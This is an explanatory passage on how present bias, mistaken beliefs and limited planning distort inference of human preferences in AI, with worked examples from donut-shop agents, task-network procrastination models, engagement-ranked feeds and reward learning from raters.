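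In these models, a better option can also make a person worse off. Suppose a naive saver weights future effort and benefits at b = 0.75. She can sign up for a simple pension plan that takes an effort of 1 and then benefits her by 0.5 a day for years. Waiting a day would reduce the effort she feels by 0.25, but she would lose a day's benefit, worth 0.375 to her now, so she signs up today. Now suppose she can also choose a better plan that brings 1 a day but takes an effort of 4 to work out. She prefers it to the simple plan, but waiting a day reduces the effort she feels by 1, while the benefit she loses is worth only 0.75 to her now. Each day she plans to sign up tomorrow, and she never signs up for either plan.

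### The delay counter and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues turned these ideas into a program that can simulate a naive or sophisticated person in any sequential decision problem. Their agent keeps a delay counter d, the number of steps between the moment of planning and the reward it is evaluating. It chooses actions by the noisy-rationality formula, using values that depend on the counter:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d))

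EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here EU is the expected total of discounted rewards from that point on. To compute it, the agent has to predict its own next action a′ in the next state s′.

The two types differ only in how they predict their own future actions. The naive agent uses P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which keeps increasing the delay, so it expects its future choices to follow its present priorities. The sophisticated agent uses P(a′ | s′, 0), which resets the delay, because it knows the next action will be immediate when the time comes to take it. Both types discount rewards by the delay from the moment of planning, and d is 0 whenever either one actually acts.

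Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two simulated walkers looking for a meal, a naive one called Alice and a sophisticated one called Beth. Both prefer the vegetarian café to a donut. The shortest way to the café passes close to a donut shop, a longer way avoids it, and another donut shop lies slightly closer to the start. Evans and colleagues also give each meal an immediate and a delayed reward, so donuts can be especially tempting at close range, but one reward per meal is enough to show how the counter works. For an example with invented numbers, suppose that k = 1, a donut is worth 10, the café is worth 18, and the walkers make no random errors.

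| Meal and route | Steps from start | Value at start | Steps from the turning | Value at the turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café, short route | 8 | 18/9 = 2.0 | 3 | 18/4 = 4.5 |
| Café, long route | 9 | 18/10 = 1.8 | – | – |
| Donut shop on short route | 6 | 10/7 = 1.4 | 1 | 10/2 = 5.0 |
| Other donut shop | 5 | 10/6 = 1.7 | – | – |

Alice will reach a turning five steps along the short route, where the donut shop is one step away and the café three. Before setting out, she predicts her choice there with the counter at 5, which makes the café worth 2.0 and the donut 1.4. She takes the short route, expecting to walk past the donut shop. When she reaches the turning, the counter is back at 0, the donut is worth 5.0 and the café 4.5, and she goes into the donut shop.

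Beth resets the counter when she makes the same prediction, so she knows that she would choose the donut. To her, the short route means a donut in six steps, worth 1.4. The long route leads to the café, worth 1.8, so she takes it. If there were no long route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, since she would end up with a donut anyway. If the café were worth more than 20, she would know that she could resist the donut, and both women would walk past the donut shop on the short route.

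### Tasks with many steps

Someone walking past a donut shop faces one temptation, but someone writing a thesis or filing a tax return can have dozens of chances to put it off. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) represent such a task as a network whose points are stages of progress and whose links each have a cost. The person has to get from the start to the goal. At every point, a naive person finds the route that minimises the cost of the next link plus b times the cost of all the links after it. She follows that route for one link, then recalculates.

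In their first example, b is 1/2 and there are three routes.

| Route | Costs of its three links | True total | Total as judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A and B | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through C and D | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through C and E | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

She goes to C, intending to continue through D. At C, the remaining effort seems to her to be 8 + 4 = 12 through D and 2 + 8 = 10 through E, so she switches to E. Her route takes the most effort of the three, although she chose it to avoid a single step that took a lot of effort.

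Present bias can also make people give up. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects to earn a reward of 16. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. With b = ½, she counts later effort and rewards at half their value. At first she plans to do one project in each of the last two weeks. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 units, while leaving both to the end seems to take 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she postpones both. In the last week the projects take 9 units, but the reward comes later and is worth only 8 to her, so she drops out.

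If the teacher makes the first project due by the end of the second week, the student finishes the course. In the second week she weighs an effort of 6 against a reward of 8 and does one project, and in the last week she does the other, which takes an effort of 4. The deadline helps her by removing an option, which could never help someone with consistent preferences.

Kleinberg and Oren start from a story that the economist George Akerlof told about himself in 1991. Every day for months, he planned to post a parcel the next day. If posting it takes effort c and each day's delay does harm x, measured in the same units, a naive person waits whenever x is less than (1 − b) · c. With b = 1/2, he will put off an hour's work every day as long as the harm from a day's delay is equivalent to less than half an hour's work. If the limit is 100 days, the total harm from delay can be nearly 50 times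 the effort of doing the work.

Procrastination does much more harm if the task itself grows. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish starts at 1 and is multiplied by μ each day. On day j, finishing now takes μ^j, while finishing tomorrow seems to him to take b · μ^(j+1), so he delays whenever μ is below 1/b. With b = 1/2, he will put off a task that grows by 90% a day, and after ten delays it takes 1.9^10, or about 613, times as much effort as it would have at the start.

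Kleinberg and Oren proved that extreme waste of this kind requires a structure like Akerlof's parcel. If the ratio between the effort a person spends and the least effort possible grows exponentially with the number of stages, then a fixed share of the stages must form a long chain with a separate route to the goal from each part of it, where neighbouring stages may be counted as one. They also conjectured that this structure is the worst case, and *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed it. For a designer, the dangerous tasks are therefore those a person could finish at any time and can always leave until tomorrow.

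This simplified model assumes that the person is naive, her b is fixed, and γ is 1. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) lists several extensions, including one in which b varies randomly from step to step and another in which past costs also influence people's plans.

Kleinberg and Oren also show that, although b can take any value between 0 and 1, people with different values of b take at most as many different routes through a task as it has links. Each route therefore fits a range of values, so watching a person complete a single task can only narrow b to a range.

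### How strong present bias is

Theorists like b = 1/2 because it makes the arithmetic easy, but measured values are mostly higher. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies. For money, the average b was 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for researchers' tendency to report results that show the bias. For other rewards, it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). In tasks where people had to work, present bias was stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as real consumption.

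The estimates behind these averages vary widely. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), an earlier analysis of 62 papers by the same economists, found that 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias, and 7% showed a bias towards the future. Students were less biased than adults in general, and whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no significant difference. The estimates for money also seemed to drift towards 1 over the years. The corrected average in the earlier analysis was 0.87, lower than in the later one.

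Many of these studies use the convex time budget, in which a volunteer divides a sum of money or an amount of work between an earlier and a later date. She might do this about 20 times, with different dates and interest rates, and sometimes the earlier date is today. If she shifts money towards the earlier date only when that date is today, her b is below 1. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method. They too found present bias on average, but the estimates differed widely between studies, mainly depending on whether the reward was money.

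Choices about money may not measure present bias at all. The models concern when people enjoy or suffer something, but few people spend a payment the moment they get it. If a volunteer has savings, taking 20 dollars today instead of next month may not change what she eats or does this evening, so even a strongly biased person could choose patiently. Other problems can make an unbiased person look impatient. A volunteer who doubts that the experimenter will pay her later, or who would have to make a second trip to collect the money, has a good reason to take it now. Several studies that carefully controlled for these problems found no present bias for money.

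In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to schedule tedious work, which, unlike money, they can't store or borrow. They report very little inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about effort. People who showed more present bias in their work schedules were also more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that the measure picks up a real problem with self-control and that some people know they have it.

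But an experiment in Kenya suggests that present bias for money does exist and that earlier studies may have missed it by paying too slowly. In *How Soon is Now?*, researchers sent payments to 494 people by mobile phone, some straight after the session and others at the close of the business day. They estimated b to be between 0.902 and 0.924, but only for people paid straight away. Imai and colleagues also mention a 2018 experiment in which a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias.

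The period people treat as "now" may therefore be very short. The formal models treat everything in the current step as immediate, and in the report example a step lasts a week. If a few hours are enough to weaken the bias, b depends on how long the modeller makes a step, and a value measured over minutes may not suit a model whose steps last days. Certainty seems to matter too. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far more present bias when the consequences of a choice were certain as well as immediate.

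Some of the examples turn out differently with the measured averages. At b = 0.75, a naive person would write the report on the first Saturday, because three quarters of 5 is more than 3. She would still put it off if the second film were worth less than 4. She would also keep putting off a task that grew by 30% a day, and after ten delays it would take about 14 times the original effort. At b = 0.938, she would keep delaying only if the task grew by no more than about 6% a day, so after ten delays it would take less than twice the original effort. Slow, repeated losses remain possible at either value. The parcel stays at home as long as the loss from a day's delay is less than a quarter of the effort of posting it at b = 0.75, or less than about 6% of that effort at b = 0.938.

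An observer who includes present bias in a human model therefore has to decide which measurement of b to trust. If the smoker is naive and his b is 0.938, his daily smoking implies that a free day is worth at most 2.8 to him, only slightly above the limit of 2.5 for a man with no bias. If his b is 0.75, the limit is 4.

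## What goes wrong when a procrastinator is read as rational

The naive woman with four weeks to write a report misses the best film, a loss of 13, when she could have written the report on the first Saturday for a loss of 3. Suppose an observer sees only that she wrote it on the fourth Saturday and has to infer how much she would lose by writing it on each of the four.

With β = 1, noisy rationality gives the probability that she waits on any Saturday as

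P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(value of writing today − value of waiting))

To keep the arithmetic short, we value waiting at the value of the best later Saturday, as if she would make no random errors after today. On the first Saturday, a consistent person with the true costs compares −3 for acting now with −5 for waiting, and waits with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119. The naive woman has a b of 1/2, so she compares −3 with −2.5 and waits with probability 0.622.

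| Saturday | Writing today | Waiting (consistent) | P(wait) | Waiting (naive) | P(wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5 | 0.119 | −2.5 | 0.622 |
| 2 | −5 | −8 | 0.0474 | −4 | 0.731 |
| 3 | −8 | −13 | 0.0067 | −6.5 | 0.818 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that she waits every time:

consistent: 0.119 × 0.0474 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.00004

naive: 0.622 × 0.731 × 0.818 ≈ 0.37

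The delay is almost 10,000 times as probable if she is naive as if she is consistent. An observer who knew the costs and considered both models would recognise her present bias from a single report. But an observer who has only the consistent model must explain the delay by inferring different costs. If the costs fell over the four weeks, say 13, 8, 5 and 3, a consistent person would wait with probabilities of 0.99995, 0.993 and 0.881. The probability of waiting all three times would then be 0.87, about 23,000 times what it is under the true costs. The observer concludes that she would have hated to miss the first film and hardly minded missing the last, when the opposite is true.

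A lower β only slows this down. For every positive β, a consistent person facing rising costs is less than 50% likely to wait each time, so the probability of three delays stays below 1/8. That probability also stays above 1/8 for every positive β if costs are falling. At β = 0.1 the observer favours falling costs by only 3.5 to one, but after eight such reports the odds are back above 20,000 to one.

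An assistant that relied on this inference would book the next report for the fourth Saturday, expecting it to cost her 3 when it would cost 13. A deadline on the second Saturday would cut her cost from 13 to 5, but if someone suggested one, the assistant would calculate that it raised her cost from 3 to 8 and advise against it. Even with the right costs, an assistant that assumes consistent preferences can never see any use in a deadline. O'Donoghue and Rabin call savings clubs and similar commitments "smoking guns", because no consistent preferences can explain them. The observer could therefore learn from a request for a deadline that the model was wrong, but a naive person would not make one.

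The observer could keep the true costs and infer that the woman is extremely impatient. With a γ of 0.5 per week and no present bias, the probability of three delays is 0.56, even higher than for the naive woman. But at that rate a benefit a year away keeps less than a trillionth of its value. Economists can get similarly odd figures from real behaviour. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes households that run out of food before the end of the month. Fitting their behaviour with exponential discounting would require a discount factor of 0.23 per year, but surveys found the households growing more desperate as the month went on, which suggests that they had not planned to run out. Inferring extreme impatience also gets the woman's plans wrong. Someone with a γ of 0.5 intends from the start to write on the fourth Saturday, so an assistant that thought she was this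 impatient would again leave the report until last.

With pleasures, the observer makes the opposite mistake. The naive woman with a film coupon used it on the third film, worth 8, when she could have waited for one worth 13. At β = 1, a consistent person would make that choice with a probability of about 0.007, and a naive person with a probability of 0.65. An observer who assumes consistency will infer that she liked the third film more than the fourth. The same observer will infer that the sophisticated woman, who used her coupon at once because she foresaw her own weakness, liked the worst film best.

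### Inferring the bias together with the wants

In the donut-shop work, Evans and colleagues tried to avoid such mistakes by having their program infer the bias and the preferences together. The program compares a large set of possible walkers, each defined by five things: how much the walker values each restaurant, which restaurants the walker believes are open, how steeply the walker discounts (k), whether the walker is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all, and how noisy the walker's choices are (β). It starts by treating every value within fixed ranges as equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule to every combination on a grid, using the probability that such a walker would take the observed route.

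The program infers two good explanations for why Alice sets off towards the vegetarian café and ends up in the donut shop. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, since she headed for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop. Beth's detour takes her past a noodle shop. If the noodle shop is closed, she may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed. The program links what Beth believed to what she likes, so the more confident she was that the noodle shop was open, the more she probably likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

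For the three episodes with two visits to the donut shop and one to the café, the program assigns the café explanation a probability of only 0.59, with a margin of 0.05. That probability rises when Evans and colleagues set the program to treat very noisy choices as less likely from the start.

To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make the same ones. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 percentage points is only about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. A 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 68%, so people may be evenly split. The closeness of 54% to the inferred probability of 0.59 is also weak evidence that the inferences were sensible, because the share of people who choose an answer is not the same as the probability that the answer is right.

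Two other experiments asked people to explain a single walk. In one, 120 people first saw two earlier walks that suggested the walker preferred the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. The group that saw Alice's route rated giving in to temptation highest, and the group that saw Beth's rated avoiding temptation highest. The other explanations were a wish for variety, a liking for long walks and a plain preference for donuts. However, temptation was on the list people were given, and the earlier walks had ruled out some of the other explanations.

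In the other experiment, volunteers had much less to go on. They saw no earlier walks, did not know whether the walker was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The program and the volunteers ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most likely in each case, but both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. The program ranked temptation lower because it explains the route only if the values of the café and the donut fall within a narrow range.

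These experiments suggest that people consider temptation when they explain behaviour and that a program can do so too. They can't show that the program's inferences are correct, because those inferences were checked against human judgements. If people misunderstand temptation, a program that agrees with them is wrong in the same way. The setting was also simple, a small grid with a few restaurants. Evans and colleagues called their paper a first step and named more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgement as the two priorities for later work.

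### What unlimited data cannot settle

Often no record of a present-biased person's behaviour, however much longer than three walks, can reveal what she wants. Skalse and Abate prove this in their paper on non-exponential discounting. It holds even when the observer knows exactly how she discounts, how noisy her choices are and how likely she is to take each action in every situation.

Their gym example, in which a naive woman with a k of 1 buys a membership and then goes home, can illustrate why. Another woman with the same bias might enjoy owning a membership, mildly dislike exercise and gain nothing from exercising.

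| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise, one step later | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

At the gym, exercising seems to be worth −1 to the woman who wants to be fit, as before, and to the woman who likes having a membership. At the outset, buying a membership is worth 1 to both, though the first expects to exercise and the second expects to go home. Every choice therefore has the same value for both women, so noisy rationality gives their choices identical probabilities whatever β is, and an observer could never tell them apart. Yet without the bias, the first would exercise, for a gain of 14, and the second would still go home. An assistant should encourage the first to stay at the gym and leave the second alone.

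Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity exactly for naive and sophisticated people. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if, within each state, the difference between the values they assign is the same for every available action. In the gym example, the two functions differ only in the state where the benefits arrive. She has no choice to make there, so the difference doesn't affect what she does.

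If a person discounts exponentially, this ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that uses the same γ in the same setting, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour recommend the same actions. For other discount functions, Skalse and Abate show that the problem in the gym example arises in almost every environment. Whatever the true reward function is, another one fits the behaviour equally well but has a different best policy for a consistent person. The only exception is a consistent person whose discount factor matches the observed person's drop in value over the first step. In the gym example that means a γ of 0.5, and the woman who wants to be fit would also go home with that γ, so the exception doesn't help anyone correct for her bias.

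The proofs cover tasks that end after a limited number of steps, and Skalse and Abate do not claim to know which of their models fits people best. The proofs also do not rule out using other evidence. If the gym's benefits came during the workout, the woman who wants to be fit would exercise and the other would not, so watching both in this second environment would tell them apart. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same difficulty in programs that help people with physiotherapy: in one environment, a short-sighted patient and a patient who cares little about recovery both avoid the exercises. Data from several environments can help, but finding the most informative ones is a hard search problem. Patients may also delay for other reasons. *Now or later*, which fits a model to students' work over a semester, points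 out that the effort a task takes and the chance of completing it also affect when people start. An observer who has to learn the bias as well as the reward function faces a harder problem than the one Skalse and Abate consider, because a more general impossibility result applies.

### When a cruder model is good enough

Sometimes a person tells the assistant what she wants, so it does not have to infer her goal. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) consider an app that reminds people to do their physiotherapy. The app only has to decide when to send a reminder. A reminder makes the person more far-sighted for one time step, but unnecessary reminders annoy her. The paper examines whether the app should model her discounting as hyperbolic, which takes far more computation, or use an exponential approximation.

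Moore and colleagues propose an exponential model with γ = 1/(1 + k). It matches hyperbolic discounting over the first step of delay and then keeps falling at the same rate, while the hyperbolic curve flattens out. With k = 1, a reward three steps away has a weight of 1/4 in the hyperbolic model and 1/8 in the exponential one. The approximation therefore underestimates how much the user cares about a distant goal. They prove that an app using it will never miss a reminder she needs, provided the app knows how her actions lead from one state to another, she makes no random errors, and the app assumes a reminder works as well as possible. They also prove that a larger γ causes fewer unnecessary reminders, and their γ is always larger than exp(−k), the value economists commonly use.

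They then relaxed these assumptions in simulations with 1,000 random environments of 8 to 20 states, each with a goal and a closer but less rewarding distraction. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, but the exponential models still did better than the hyperbolic one when the app had to learn how the environment worked. The hyperbolic model predicted more accurately how much people valued their options, but it was very sensitive to errors in what the app had learned about the environment. In a few cases it wrongly predicted that someone would reach the goal alone, so the app did not step in. When the app knew the environment from the start, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app with perfect knowledge of the person. A γ learned from each person's behaviour did worse than the fixed value when the goal was close, and the gap narrowed when the goal was further away.

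So a deliberately pessimistic model can be better than an accurate one for deciding when to send a reminder. But this result is little help in inferring what people want. Moore and colleagues' formula would give a γ of 0.5 for someone who halves the value of everything one step away, and that value fitted the woman's three delays very well. A model with that γ would correctly predict that she needs a reminder, but treating it as a description of what she wants led to the conclusion that she would rather write the report last. Moore and colleagues also left preference reversals out of their formal model, so it cannot represent someone who would like to commit herself in advance, and they used no real people. They suggest testing whether a well-chosen exponential model would be enough for IRL too. It would not be enough for the women at the gym, because the two behave identically and no single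 model can be used to tell which of them needs help.

Other researchers have designed ways to help the present-biased people in Kleinberg and Oren's task networks. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) looks for tempting tasks to remove or shortcuts to add so that the person reaches the end. In *Delta Matters*, Akagi and Kurashima extend the mathematics of such interventions to people whose γ is below 1. These designs also start with a goal that someone has already chosen.

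### Feeds that optimise engagement

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a social media feed, usually have no stated goal to work from. They rank items largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, comments and time spent watching, and so treat engagement as evidence of what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach.

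Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform that can see how long its users stay, but not how much they benefit, can make them worse off even if it wants only to make them happy. Their model sets aside the explanation many people give for such feeds, which is that companies put profit before their users.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a reflective part, system 2. After each item, system 2 wants to go on with probability q and is otherwise finished for the day. But with probability p the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next one whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Each item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. Items are worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing once it has lost interest, but the user still loses W on each further item until one fails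 to appeal to system 1.

On average, system 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and system 1 then holds the user for another p/(1 − p). The expected length of a session, T, and its expected value to the user, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 is sophisticated, meaning it foresees what system 1 will do, so the user stays away altogether if S is negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more moreish has the following effect.

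| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that gradually raises p, the moreishness of its content, sees engagement climb steadily and concludes that users are happier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user gets no value. If the platform raises p slightly further, the people who had been spending the most time on it suddenly delete their accounts.

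The length of a session does not show which kind of content the platform has. When p is 0.75, as in the table, a session of eight items is worth 2 to the user. When p is 0 and q is 0.875, a session also lasts eight items, but it is worth 8. An experiment that compares two versions of the feed cannot distinguish these cases if it measures only how long people stay. A browser extension that reordered the feed purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem.

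A platform need not avoid everything that appeals to impulse, because enjoyable content may also be more moreish. If v rises by 0.8 times p in the example above, the value to the user goes up from 5 to 6 as p increases from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.90. Engagement is a good guide to that value until p reaches 0.5 and a bad one afterwards, and the platform would need other information to know whether p had passed that point. The model also makes the simplifying assumptions that items don't vary systematically during a session, that past use doesn't change later tastes as an addiction would, and that system 2's view counts as the user's real interest.

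In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) followed customers of an online DVD rental service for four months and found systematic differences between what they expected to want and what they later chose. A service that looked only at what its customers watched would conclude that they had little interest in documentaries, while one that looked only at what they ordered might conclude that they had a lot.

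*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, without displaying them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

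Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than the latest tweets from the same accounts, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. It also made people feel worse about that side. Yet people did not prefer the political tweets it selected to the latest ones. If impulses played no part, the ranking should have selected political tweets that people valued more. The ranked tweets left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier, which the researchers had not expected.

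A later study suggests that the gap between engagement and stated wants is more than random error. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds built from what young adults said they wanted with a feed that maximised engagement. The stated-preference feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than a randomly ordered feed did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of what people want, the overlap could fall to chance but should not be systematically below it. The engagement feed also gave less weight to trustworthiness in its top positions.

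The two studies differ on whether asking people what they want might narrow the views they see. Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preference would reduce anger and hostility but might show people more of what they already agreed with. In the 2026 study, feeds that participants curated themselves contained about as much content from across the political spectrum as the engagement feed did, and participants said they wanted diverse views. People may claim worthier tastes than they have, so a system needs a human model to interpret their answers as much as to interpret their clicks.

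Platforms have some evidence in favour of engagement ranking. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for long periods. Those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the differences lasted for months or years. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to visit, so the higher return rate under engagement ranking suggests that it makes visits worthwhile for more people. But these experiments compared complete ranking systems, which also use signals other than engagement. And in the model, users keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything more than the alternative, so we cannot tell from return rates how much better a feed with less pull on system 1 would be.

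## False beliefs, limited planning and loss aversion

A person who isn't tempted by immediate pleasures can still act against her own interests. The Bellman equation assumes that people know where their actions lead, add up consequences as far ahead as they matter, and weigh each outcome by its real probability, but people do none of these perfectly.

### Walking to a closed noodle shop

To represent mistaken beliefs, Evans and colleagues replace the true state of the world with the probabilities that a person gives to the possible states. She then judges an action by

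EU(a) = Σ p(s) · EU(s, a)

where p(s) is her probability that s is the real state. When she sees something new, such as a dark shop window, she updates p by Bayes' rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values noodles at 10 and a meal at the café at 7. If she walks to the noodle shop and finds it closed, she can still walk back to the café, but the extra distance reduces the value of that option to 4. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the shop is open, so she expects a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 from going there first. Since this is more than 7, she sets out for the noodle shop, unaware that it closed last week.

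An observer who assumes she knew the shop had closed sees her choose an option worth 4 over one worth 7. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the probability of that choice is 5%, compared with 92% for someone with her belief. The observer must either treat the walk as a random error or infer that she values the walk itself at 3 or more. An assistant that acted on the second explanation would keep sending her the long way round, when she only needs to be told that the shop has closed.

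### Steering a machine with the wrong physics in mind

People can also misjudge what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person plans sensibly, with some noise, but uses her own version of the transitions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q̂(s, a))

Q̂(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V̂(s′)]

T̂(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to action a leading from state s to s′, and V̂ is her estimate of the next state's value. The rationality coefficient β is 1 here. Standard IRL uses the same equations with the true T in place of T̂, so it attributes the effects of her false beliefs to her reward function.

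The observer first watches the person on tasks whose goals it already knows and finds the T̂ that makes her actions most probable. It then uses that T̂ to infer what she wants in a new task. The first step needs several tasks with different goals, because if she only ever steers towards one target, the observer can explain anything she does by supposing that she thinks every button leads there.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated people who had mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard IRL could not learn their rewards, but IRL with the learned T̂ recovered them accurately. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-step method.

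They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. In most attempts the craft crashed or flew off the screen, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity. The learned T̂ described a slower game than the real one, in which their button presses would have worked better. An assistant then used T̂ to infer where a player was trying to go, and chose the thruster that would take the craft there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed less. They rated whether the game had carried out their intended actions on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.25 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

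That is good evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players held false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone might understand the physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one takes too much thought. Slow reactions could produce the same result, since a player who presses every button late would also do better in a slower game. The difference doesn't matter for an assistant that only corrects the steering, but it matters for teaching, because a lesson on gravity helps only a player who has gravity wrong. The players' goal was known throughout, so only the simulations tested whether the method can infer what people want.

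### Separating goals from beliefs in comparisons

Developers often show people two short clips of a robot's behaviour and ask which is better. The answer depends partly on what the person expects to happen after each clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Marklund and Van Roy (2024), addresses this case. For example, a robot starts on the second square from the left in a corridor of eight squares. Treasure on the rightmost square is worth 10 points, and each step takes away 1 point. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right.

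One rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the corridor on the left reappears on the right, while another knows that it doesn't.

| Clip | Reward within the clip | Expected afterwards, if it loops | Total | Expected afterwards, if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one step left | −1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B: two steps right | −2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, although both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly. The most common model adds up only the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that everyone prefers A. A newer model scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, and assumes that raters know which action is best. An observer who used the newer model and knew that the corridor has no loop would conclude from the first rater's choice that she likes something at the left-hand end.

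Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the sum in the table:

score = Σ r(s, a) + V(last state)

They call this the bootstrapped return. V is the value the rater expects to follow the clip, whether or not she is right, and the learner estimates it together with the reward r. The data let the learner separate the two because a square's reward counts whenever the robot acts there, while V counts only where the clip stops. If the first rater sees clips that cross the left-hand square but end elsewhere, she doesn't rate them higher for crossing it, so the learner can attribute her preference for clip A to V rather than to the square's reward.

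Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a rater judges clips in this way, and expects the events in a clip to have no permanent effect on the future, then the fitted r ranks long-run outcomes as the rater does, even when V rests on false beliefs. In their simulation, two raters with the same goal but different beliefs about walls chose between clips on a grid of 25 squares, and the method recovered the same reward function from both. But it was slow, taking about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards. Learning is faster with pairs of clips that end on the same square, because V then cancels out. The simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly, so the result doesn't show how people judge clips.

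### A trial with mistaken feedback givers

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about the world change the feedback they give. They ran a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates, who helped plan a route for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. Some participants read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. Participants never saw the elf set off, so they couldn't learn from the result.

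The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, by dragging points on a route to correct it, and by placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again. People who had read about slippery ground thought a fall more likely, and their feedback favoured routes away from the edges. This change in belief accounted for a shift in feedback of 0.59 standard deviations when the pictures showed dry grass and 0.33 when they showed ice. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

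The instructions shifted feedback by a further 0.48 (grass) and 0.66 (ice) that the measured beliefs did not account for. The study measured beliefs with a single rating of how likely the elf was to slip, which may have missed part of what people believed. Some participants may also have taken the instructions as a hint about which routes to favour, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without giving advice.

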